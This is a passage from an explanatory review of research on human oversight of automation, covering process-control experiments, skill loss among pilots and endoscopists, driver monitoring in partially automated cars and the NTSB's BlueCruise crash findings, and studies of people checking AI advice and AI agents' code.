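C is the number of pairs in which the more automated version gave the better result, and D is the number in which it gave the worse result. P is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and Q is the number that differ in results. τ is 1 if more automation always helps and −1 if it always hurts.

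In the life-support experiment, for example, the students went back to diagnosing and managing faults by hand after two hours with a program. Those whose program had only diagnosed faults, or diagnosed them and recommended a response, were better at keeping the oxygen level in range than they had been at the start. Those whose program had also carried out the repairs were slightly worse than at the start. Of the three comparisons between programs, students with the most automated one did worse in two and the third was a tie, so τ is −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.82.

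Averaged over the experiments that measured each outcome, the results were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the machine working | 16 | 0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance, after it stops | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the two costs are less certain. Five of the nine experiments found that people did worse by hand after more automation. Of the eleven experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four no effect and two a gain. One of the gains came from a later experiment with 30 people by Endsley herself, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999).

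Onnasch and her colleagues tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. This is legitimate, but it halves the reported probability that chance produced the result, which was about 3% for return-to-manual performance and 5% for situation awareness. A test for effects in either direction would have given about 6% and 10%, both above the usual 5% threshold. The averages also measure how consistently automation hurt, not how much, so a two-second delay and a lost aircraft would count the same if both were statistically significant.

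Their most influential finding was that the trade-off between routine and return-to-manual performance is much steeper when machines go from only gathering or analysing information to also choosing what to do. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of machine, the average τ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The explanation, which fits Endsley and Kiris, is that people who only approve the machine's choice don't have to keep working out what is going on, as they would if they chose the action themselves.

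Only two of the six experiments, both from Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin, measured return-to-manual performance, so the −0.90 depends on those two. One is the life-support experiment, in which students whose program chose the response did as well by hand afterwards as those whose program only diagnosed the fault. Students did worse when the program also carried out the repair. So there is some evidence that people take over badly from machines that act for them, but little that the problem starts exactly when the machine begins choosing actions.

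Earlier researchers, including Endsley and Kiris, had hoped that a medium degree of automation would bring most of the benefit with few drawbacks. Onnasch and her colleagues found no such ideal point. In their view, each increase brings some benefit and some risk, and designers have to weigh them. For example, if a more automated controller saves the plant $100 a night but makes each failure $20,000 more expensive, it is worth having as long as it fails less than once in 200 nights.

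### A test with professional operators

Almost all the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in realistic simulators of nuclear plants, doubted that the results applied to professionals. In their 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*, they traced their doubts to simulator experiments going back to 1997.

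In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning singled out the four experiments with participants other than students. In one, with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no measurable effect on any outcome. In another, military personnel did worse in routine work when they had more automation. A third found no effect on routine performance or awareness. Only the fourth, with airline pilots, showed the expected benefit in routine work. None of the four showed the expected costs as the meta-analysis measured them.

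They also argued that ranking machines by degree of automation does not work for real equipment. Several airlines had tried to base their cockpit policies on a simple scale of levels but gave up, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer on and off in many combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The workshop is only an anecdote, but the airlines' experience is a strong objection to using one ranking for a whole cockpit. That objection is weaker for an experiment that changes a single function.

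In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for the trade-off in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a complete control room. Professional crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or using a computerised procedure with one of three degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than the others, and their situation awareness, as the experiment measured it, was better. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

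Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this was the wrong kind of failure to test the lumberjack effect, which is about what happens when the automated tool stops or gives bad advice. The valve broke, but the computerised procedure kept working. A tool that helps people manage faults should be useful when a fault occurs, and a more capable tool may be more useful.

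This objection seems decisive against the stronger claim, because an experiment in which the automation never fails can't show that people cope well when it does. It would be like testing whether the chemical plant's operators can manage without the controller by breaking a pump and leaving the controller on.

The other objections from Wickens and colleagues vary in strength. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not have found a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. In the awareness test, operators identified which readings were important at a given moment, but somebody can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each arrangement of the experiment had eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a moderate effect. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning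 gave this little weight because performance had not suffered, which is defensible, since people are often poor judges of their own performance.

But showing that a test was flawed does not show that the effect exists among professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept this and call the question open. The best evidence on their side is probably Sarter and Schroeder's experiment on icing, in which wrong information hurt pilots' performance more when the aid also recommended a response. But the pilots in that experiment were dealing with bad advice and did not have to take over after a breakdown.

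Skraaning and Jamieson then proposed a model of the different ways automation fails. A critic replied that flaws in their study explained why they had not found the effect, and that the new model neglected the many barriers that can stop a failure from becoming an accident. Settling the dispute will take an experiment rather than more commentary. Researchers need to switch off the automation in a realistic simulator, without warning, while it is being used by professionals who have worked with different degrees of automation long enough to depend on it.

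### Which skills fade?

None of these experiments provides much evidence about lost skill. The students in Berlin used their programs for two hours, so they could lose track of a process but were unlikely to forget how to run it. Bainbridge's prediction was about operators who spend years watching a machine do their old job.

Flight 447 is not a clear case of skill loss either. The co-pilots had never been taught to hand-fly an A330 at high altitude, so they could not have forgotten how. But the BEA cites an internal Air France safety report that described some long-haul pilots' flying ability as poor and noted a loss of general aeronautical knowledge. The BEA also thought training practices limited pilots' ability to keep up their basic skills.

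In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tried to find out which skills pilots lose. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and had them fly routine and unusual situations with varying amounts of automation. The researchers graded the flying and occasionally asked the pilots what they were thinking about.

The pilots were still good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft manually, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a map display, some lost track of where they were. They also had difficulty working out the next navigation step and recognising when an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

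This partly reverses Bainbridge's expectation that operators would lose their feel for how far to turn a valve and when. If pilots are a guide, the night operator may still turn the valve smoothly but no longer recognise that the pressure reading is false, or know what has to happen before the feed can restart. The evidence from pilots also suggests that flying by hand with the map display still on gives them practice in the part of the job that needs it least.

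The study is small, and Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so some of the weaknesses may have been there from the start. Manual flying skill may also decay. In *Flying the Needles*, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and found that recent practice mattered more to their accuracy than their original training. Flying an approach within tight limits takes more manual skill than keeping an airliner under control, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

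Doctors who use AI during colonoscopies now provide a similar test. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025). The centres still did some examinations without AI, depending on the date, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations in the three months before AI arrived with those in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795)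 to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop. If AI caused all of it, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

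There are good reasons to doubt that it did. The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that went without AI over the same months. Anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate, including which patients came and how hurried the doctors were. The workload did change, from 795 examinations in the study before AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI, and a doctor with more patients to see may spend less time looking.

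The deskilling explanation also doesn't fit well with the results of the examinations that used AI. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier, even though AI raises detection in most trials. Unless these systems were unusually poor, something else probably lowered the rate in both groups, such as healthier patients or busier doctors.

Three months is also very quick for experienced doctors to lose a skill. If AI did cause some of the drop, the doctors may have got used to waiting for it to mark a spot and searched less actively when it was off. That would be closer to the passive thinking that Endsley and Kiris described than to forgetting, and it might wear off after a few weeks of unaided work. A better study would follow the same doctors for a year or more, alongside colleagues at centres without AI. Independent reviewers would check the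 recordings to see whether a doctor missed an adenoma that was on the screen or never pointed the camera at it.

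## What has partly automated driving shown?

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch for anything it misses and take over at once. Pilots and plant operators train for years to do much the same job, while car owners get little or no training. More than half of the new models on sale in the United States in 2023 offered partial automation, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research body that car insurers fund. This makes it the largest field test so far of how untrained people monitor automation.

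The system combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, with lane centring, which does the steering. Engineers class it as Level 2, and under the standard that defines the levels, a Level 2 system is expected to fail to recognise some events. The night operator at the chemical plant is mostly watching for the controller to break, but the driver must also watch for situations that the system can't handle even when it is working properly, and there may be no alarm when one arises.

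### How a car checks its driver

No sensor can measure attention directly, so cars measure something that usually goes with it. Many have a torque sensor in the steering column or wheel, which registers small turning forces from the driver's hands but may miss a hand resting still. Other cars have a camera that follows the driver's head and eyes. If these sensors detect no sign of attention for too long, the car gives an attention reminder, then more insistent ones.

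Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph on certain mapped highways, while a camera monitors whether they are looking at the road. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the system worked in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. If the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, a warning appeared, usually with a chime. Louder and more urgent warnings followed, and finally the car braked.

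A forward glance of only 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer. A driver could therefore look down for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2 and repeat this for a whole trip, with eyes off the road 96% of the time, without getting a warning.

Ford designed the camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. The car had a separate drowsiness detector, but it relied on variations in the driver's steering, so it could not work during hands-free driving, when a tired driver has the least to do.

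### Effort and attention

The most obvious expected benefit of partial automation is less work for the driver. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. The table shows the average change, in standard deviations, when the automation was on. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

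| Outcome | Samples | Change with automation on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 17 | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, all studies | 10 | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side tasks, simulators only | 3 | +0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side tasks, real roads only | 7 | +0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

On average, supervising partial automation took no measurably less effort than driving by hand. But when people had a side task in both conditions, they rated driving by hand as clearly more demanding (a difference of 0.58). Without a side task, the two felt about the same. Partial automation seems to make it easier to do something else while driving, which drivers are not supposed to do.

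The evidence on the effect of time at the wheel is mixed. In three studies, drivers' responses to a test signal slowed more over the journey with the automation on than with it off, as expected from the vigilance decrement, but in another study their responses got faster.

The finding about glances is the most secure. Some of the extra glances went to the instrument panel, which shows what the system is doing, and those may be part of good monitoring. But glances to other places off the road also rose, by 0.40. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had left out studies with null results.

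They did find such signs for side tasks, and the overall increase in side tasks comes mainly from three simulator samples, where drivers can pick up a phone without endangering anyone. On real roads, the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

### A month with the system

Most of those experiments lasted no more than a few hours, and habits take longer to form. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people around Boston a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts reviewed video of highway driving and noted when drivers were eating, grooming, handling a phone or using the car's controls and screen. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the three-year study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

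| Group | Weeks | Time distracted, driving by hand | Time distracted, Pilot Assist on | Hours with Pilot Assist on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Between the updates | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| After both updates | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first fortnight, drivers in the two earlier groups were distracted less with Pilot Assist on than off, but in the second fortnight they were distracted more with it on. They may have started cautiously and become complacent after repeated drives without trouble. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) oversimplifies these results by summarising them as more distraction with Pilot Assist in all three groups.

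These findings rest on little data, though. The figure of 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, so one driver eating a meal could change it considerably. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* used an earlier analysis of the first group to make a more dramatic claim, that after a month its drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. In the later analysis, hands-off driving in that group rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist on. The 6.2% amounted to about four minutes in total in the second fortnight.

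The third group supplied most of the data. From the start, its drivers were distracted for about a third of the time they used Pilot Assist. They also drove more than the earlier groups, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. Reagan and colleagues could not tell which of these differences mattered. Drivers chose when to switch the system on, and if they chose quiet stretches, where they might have been distracted anyway, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the automation.

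### Learning the reminders

A second month-long study examined what people learn from attention reminders. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot checked attention only through steering torque. A reminder began silently, with a grey icon of hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the icon usually turned red and a tone sounded. The last stage was a continuous tone, after which the car slowed and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

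Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders that stayed at the silent stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5.

The drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the grey icon before the car started making noise. If they had been learning to pay attention, both rates should have fallen. By the fourth week, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel around a silent reminder had risen by 33 percentage points. They also looked away and did other things more during those periods. They usually ended the reminder by nudging the wheel, in 126 cases with a knee or some other part of the body.

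The torque sensor probably encouraged this. About half of the silent reminders came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. People who get a warning while following the rules will reasonably conclude that it is a prompt to nudge the wheel, whatever the manual says about attention.

Mueller and colleagues analysed only the reminders and the ten seconds on either side, so they can't say how attentive the drivers were the rest of the time. The sample was also small, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. But the study is good evidence that reminders change behaviour. They worked very well, although the car wasn't measuring the behaviour that mattered.

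### Does it prevent crashes?

More distraction need not mean more crashes. A system that steers steadily and keeps its distance might prevent more accidents than inattentive drivers cause.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked for such a benefit in police records from 17 states. Among 2017–19 Nissan Rogues, cars with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often than cars with neither. The reduction was 54% for cars that also had adaptive cruise control, and 62% for those that had Nissan's partial automation as well. Cars with partial automation and lane departure prevention also had 44% fewer crashes in which they drifted out of their lane, although lane departure prevention alone made no significant difference.

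The apparent gain in these figures probably has a cause other than partial automation. Cicchino found that it was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on. Below 37 mph, the system's lane centring works only when there is another vehicle to follow.

Better headlights may explain some of the difference in crash rates. Rogues of those years had poor headlights unless the buyer paid for a premium package, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have better ones. The difference was also greatest in the dark, which fits this explanation. But other IIHS research found that better headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Drivers who buy the more expensive version may also differ from other buyers. For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect of partial automation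 on lane departure crashes, and insurance claims for both BMW and Nissan showed no benefit beyond that of the simpler features.

None of these records show whether the system was on at the time of the crash. The cars were also early models, and most owners used the feature only occasionally, so even a real benefit or harm would be hard to detect. The distraction studies might lead one to expect more crashes among cars with partial automation, but these data don't show that either.

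Automatic emergency braking has a much better record, partly because no one has to monitor it. It acts only when a collision is close, so the driver keeps driving and has little opportunity to rely on it. Terrain warnings in aircraft divide the work in the same way. Most drivers also leave emergency braking on, so it is available when they need it.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Emergency braking can only help if the sensors recognise the obstacle. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise in hands-free mode ran into stationary vehicles at night, and neither car braked. The NTSB published its findings on both crashes in March 2026.

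| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph (limit 70) | 72.4 mph (limit 45, in a work zone) |
| Attention warnings in the last 30 seconds | Two, at 29 and 8 seconds before impact | One, at 26 seconds |
| Driver's gaze in the last five seconds | Mostly on the central screen | On the windscreen throughout |
| System's classification of the driver | Attentive | Attentive |
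| Deaths | One | Two |

In San Antonio, a Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a lit, straight highway, possibly because its driver was heavily drunk. The view was clear for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and a driver further ahead had changed lanes in time. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station and looked up three times in the last five seconds before the crash. The NTSB puts his total time looking up at no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. His final glance lasted 0.2 seconds.

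That was probably too short to recognise a stopped car he had no reason to expect. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only one scene in a hundred contained a hazard, they missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. Radiologists similarly miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Yet each of the driver's glances had reset the five-second timer, so the car gave no further warning.

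The camera in Philadelphia failed in a different way. It recorded the driver sitting upright with her eyes open and facing forward for the full five seconds. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her holding up a dark object that looks like a phone, in line with the road. The system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of the road. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre; Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. Because of the curve in the road, at her speed she could have seen the stopped cars for about five seconds, or less if the car ahead, which swerved around them, had blocked her view. At the speed limit she would have had nearly eight seconds.

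The cars were working as designed when they failed to brake. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control was designed not to slow down for vehicles that its sensors had not detected moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and braking for them is also dangerous. The owner's manual did not mention this. Emergency braking remained on, but it needed the highest level of confidence from the radar and camera together. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond in such conditions. In practice, the driver was the only protection against a stopped vehicle at highway speed.

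The NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as distraction, likely by the navigation system, stemming from overreliance on the automation. The system's inability to detect the Honda contributed. In Philadelphia, the NTSB gave the probable cause as alcohol impairment, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone, which again stemmed from overreliance. The driver's speed contributed to that crash.

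Overreliance is an inference in both cases, since neither driver gave the NTSB an interview. The inference is fairly convincing for San Antonio, where the driver received two warnings within half a minute and went back to the screen after each. It is harder to assess for Philadelphia, because the driver was drunk and holding a phone, and might well have crashed without automation.

The NTSB also found faults in Ford's design beyond the camera. Drivers could use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, although neither of these two drivers had done so. The function that adjusts speed to the posted limit was optional, and drivers could set it up to 20 mph above that limit. Hands-free driving stayed available in work zones. The NTSB counted the poor integration of speed control among the causes of the Philadelphia crash.

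The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, and it had none for emergency braking when Ford built these cars. A new standard, which most vehicles must meet by September 2029, requires cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and to at least start braking at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car that started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. Based on one study of rear-end crashes, that reduction would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to under 1%. But the standard doesn't specify how hard a car must brake above 62 mph, so the real benefit could be smaller.

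### Gaps in the crash records

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, has required manufacturers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, but they can report only the crashes they know about.

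By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. These counts don't show whether Teslas are more dangerous, because the two companies collect crash data differently. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of its reports began that way, while Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Calculating incident rates would also require the number of miles people drive with each system on, which is not available.

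NHTSA has pressed Tesla over the same problem that Mueller and colleagues studied. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars amid concern that Autopilot's controls and warnings did not do enough to prevent misuse. By April 2024, according to IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*, NHTSA was examining whether the recall had worked. The cars in the month-long study ran software from 2021 and 2022, so its results describe Autopilot before the recall.

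A report that the system was engaged is also weak evidence of what caused a crash. NHTSA's rule covers any serious crash in which the system was in use within the previous 30 seconds, which is long enough for a driver to switch it off and make an unrelated mistake. A driver can also take over part of the task without switching the system off. BlueCruise, for example, stays on in its hands-on-wheel mode when the driver accelerates past 80 mph. In July 2026 the NTSB announced a preliminary finding that a driver in Texas had overridden the system before a crash. If the driver was controlling the car, it would be a mistake to blame the automation for missing a hazard or the driver for failing to monitor the automation.

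Investigators can tell these cases apart only if the car records what the system and the driver were each doing. The main BlueCruise module in the San Antonio Ford saved no data from the crash, and the one in the Philadelphia car saved two seconds from before the impact. Since July 2022 the European Union has required new models to record the state of all their accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA planned to consider adding such data to the American requirements but dropped the plan in 2025.

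## Can people oversee AI advice and AI agents?

Drivers and plant operators watch a machine carry out a physical task, while people who oversee AI systems more often judge something the system has written. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis gets one piece of advice, which doesn't affect the patient until the doctor acts on it. A programmer who gives a job to an AI agent is supervising a series of actions. The agent may read files, run commands, change code in a dozen places and test it before reporting back, so the programmer has to decide when to check the agent's work as well as whether the result is right.

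Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated, a 100-step job has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake. Agents catch some of their own errors, but a supervisor can't assume the whole job is reliable because each step is.

### Does a person improve on the AI's answer?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

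| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI when alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In two experiments with the same design, people working with an AI did better than the AI alone on the task where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse on the task where they were less accurate. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

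People judging the reviews seem to have overruled the AI too often when it was right. If their mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, the two would have disagreed on about 48% of reviews. Siding with the AI every time would have settled 69% of those disagreements correctly. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have settled only about 60% of them correctly, which is still better than chance. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves.

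The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because picking the better of two scores after the experiment picks up some luck, particularly in small samples. A checker who slightly lowers average accuracy could also still be worth having if they stop a rare fatal error, and these experiments mostly did not test for that.

Most of the AI in those experiments was older software that made predictions or classifications. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 420 papers that hardly overlap with the first set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Results varied enormously between experiments and tended to be better when the person and the AI did different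 parts of the task, though the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this second analysis. Its authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The results agree with those of their earlier, manual analysis, which is reassuring, but comparing the two would not reveal an error that affected both.

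One exception to the average is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which reports that people working with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, did better than GPT-4o alone. Working with it raised people's scores by 24 percentage points on average. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers. Still, if the pattern in the last row of the table holds, having a person make the final decision becomes more likely to lower the average result each time AI overtakes people at another task.

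### Doctors who get wrong advice

Oversight matters when advice is bad, but averages over many experiments mix good advice with bad. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, directly tested how doctors respond to bad advice. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

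About 70% of the doctors chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% of the time in the other group.

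The 14 points are an average over six cases, three of which came with good advice. If the flawed advice didn't lower scores on those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone. Doctors should also expect a good system to make errors in far fewer than half of cases. The frequent errors might have made some of them suspicious, in which case they would be more likely to miss rarer errors.

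Doctors do not always follow bad advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which a wrong answer with a convincing explanation cut laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. But a course on AI's weaknesses evidently did not stop the doctors in Pakistan from following bad advice.

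### Thirty-six programmers and a faulty agent

Code is a good test of whether people can oversee an agent, because researchers can check whether it works. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks in Python, in two rounds of three. An AI agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They also had to run a set of automatic checks before submitting the work. The researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

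In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one of the three tasks. On another, it had a visible fault that made the checks fail and produced a comment explaining why. On the third, it had a silent fault that the checks missed. In one silent fault, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's total. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

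Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 faults they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high for the faults they missed as for those they fixed, so asking the programmers how sure they were would not have helped a manager find the bad code.

Few of them had simply skipped the job. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each person did and where it stopped short.

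| What happened in the 43 misses | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

Most misses therefore came from checks that could not have found the fault. This makes it hard to measure oversight by counting what people do, since a log would show most of these programmers testing and asking questions. Time looks like a better guide. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But some of the extra five minutes must have gone on the repair, so the difference in checking time was smaller than that.

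Skill seems to have helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Results also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They checked about as often as before, but chose better tests and understood the results better.

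After a visible failure, participants fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues think the visible failure may have prompted people to check properly, and that a single success was enough to stop them.

The evidence for this is thin, and the researchers themselves call the result suggestive. The 11 cases came from six people, and the difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers found it after splitting up a broader comparison, in which a visible failure earlier in the round had made no difference overall. The detection rate of 1 in 11 is also oddly low. If the effect of the visible failure had merely worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%, the rate when the silent fault came first. The explanation doesn't account for a drop to 9%. Fix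 rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, and although the difference survived an adjustment for this, chance could account for much of it.

The study has other limits. Participants were between 19 and 35, averaging 25, and most rated themselves as intermediate programmers. The tasks were short, the researchers planted the faults, and one participant said the work felt too unimportant to put much effort into. Professionals who know their own code and have to maintain it might do considerably better. But two-thirds of the agent's first attempts in the experiment were faulty, and professionals whose agents are nearly always right might do worse because they have less reason to keep checking. The study also had no group writing the code by hand, and some people in such a group would presumably have forgotten about refunds too.

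### Reviewing finished work is not keeping watch

The vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for these misses because code review is a different job. Mackworth's volunteers had about a second to notice a double jump of the pointer, whereas faulty code stays on the screen and the reviewer sets the pace. Most of the sensitivity loss in vigilance experiments came from fast events that people had to compare with a remembered standard. A reviewer with the requirements open beside the code faces neither problem, so there is no good reason to apply the half-hour rule to code review. The radiologists in the English screening trial, who also set their own pace, did not get worse over a batch.

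Findings about rarity and reliability should carry over better, because they concern what people have learned to expect. Radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare, even though they could look at each image for as long as they liked. Complacency and automation bias do not require time pressure either. The five programmers' cases in which nobody recognised the evidence on the screen resemble the life-support experiment, where students opened the right readings but still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

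People reviewing an agent's code also have to think of what might be wrong with it, while people watching dials mostly know what to look for. Mackworth, for example, told his volunteers exactly what a signal looked like. More alertness would not have helped a programmer who never thought about refunds. In 34 of the 43 misses, nobody had run a test that could have exposed the fault.

### Approval fatigue

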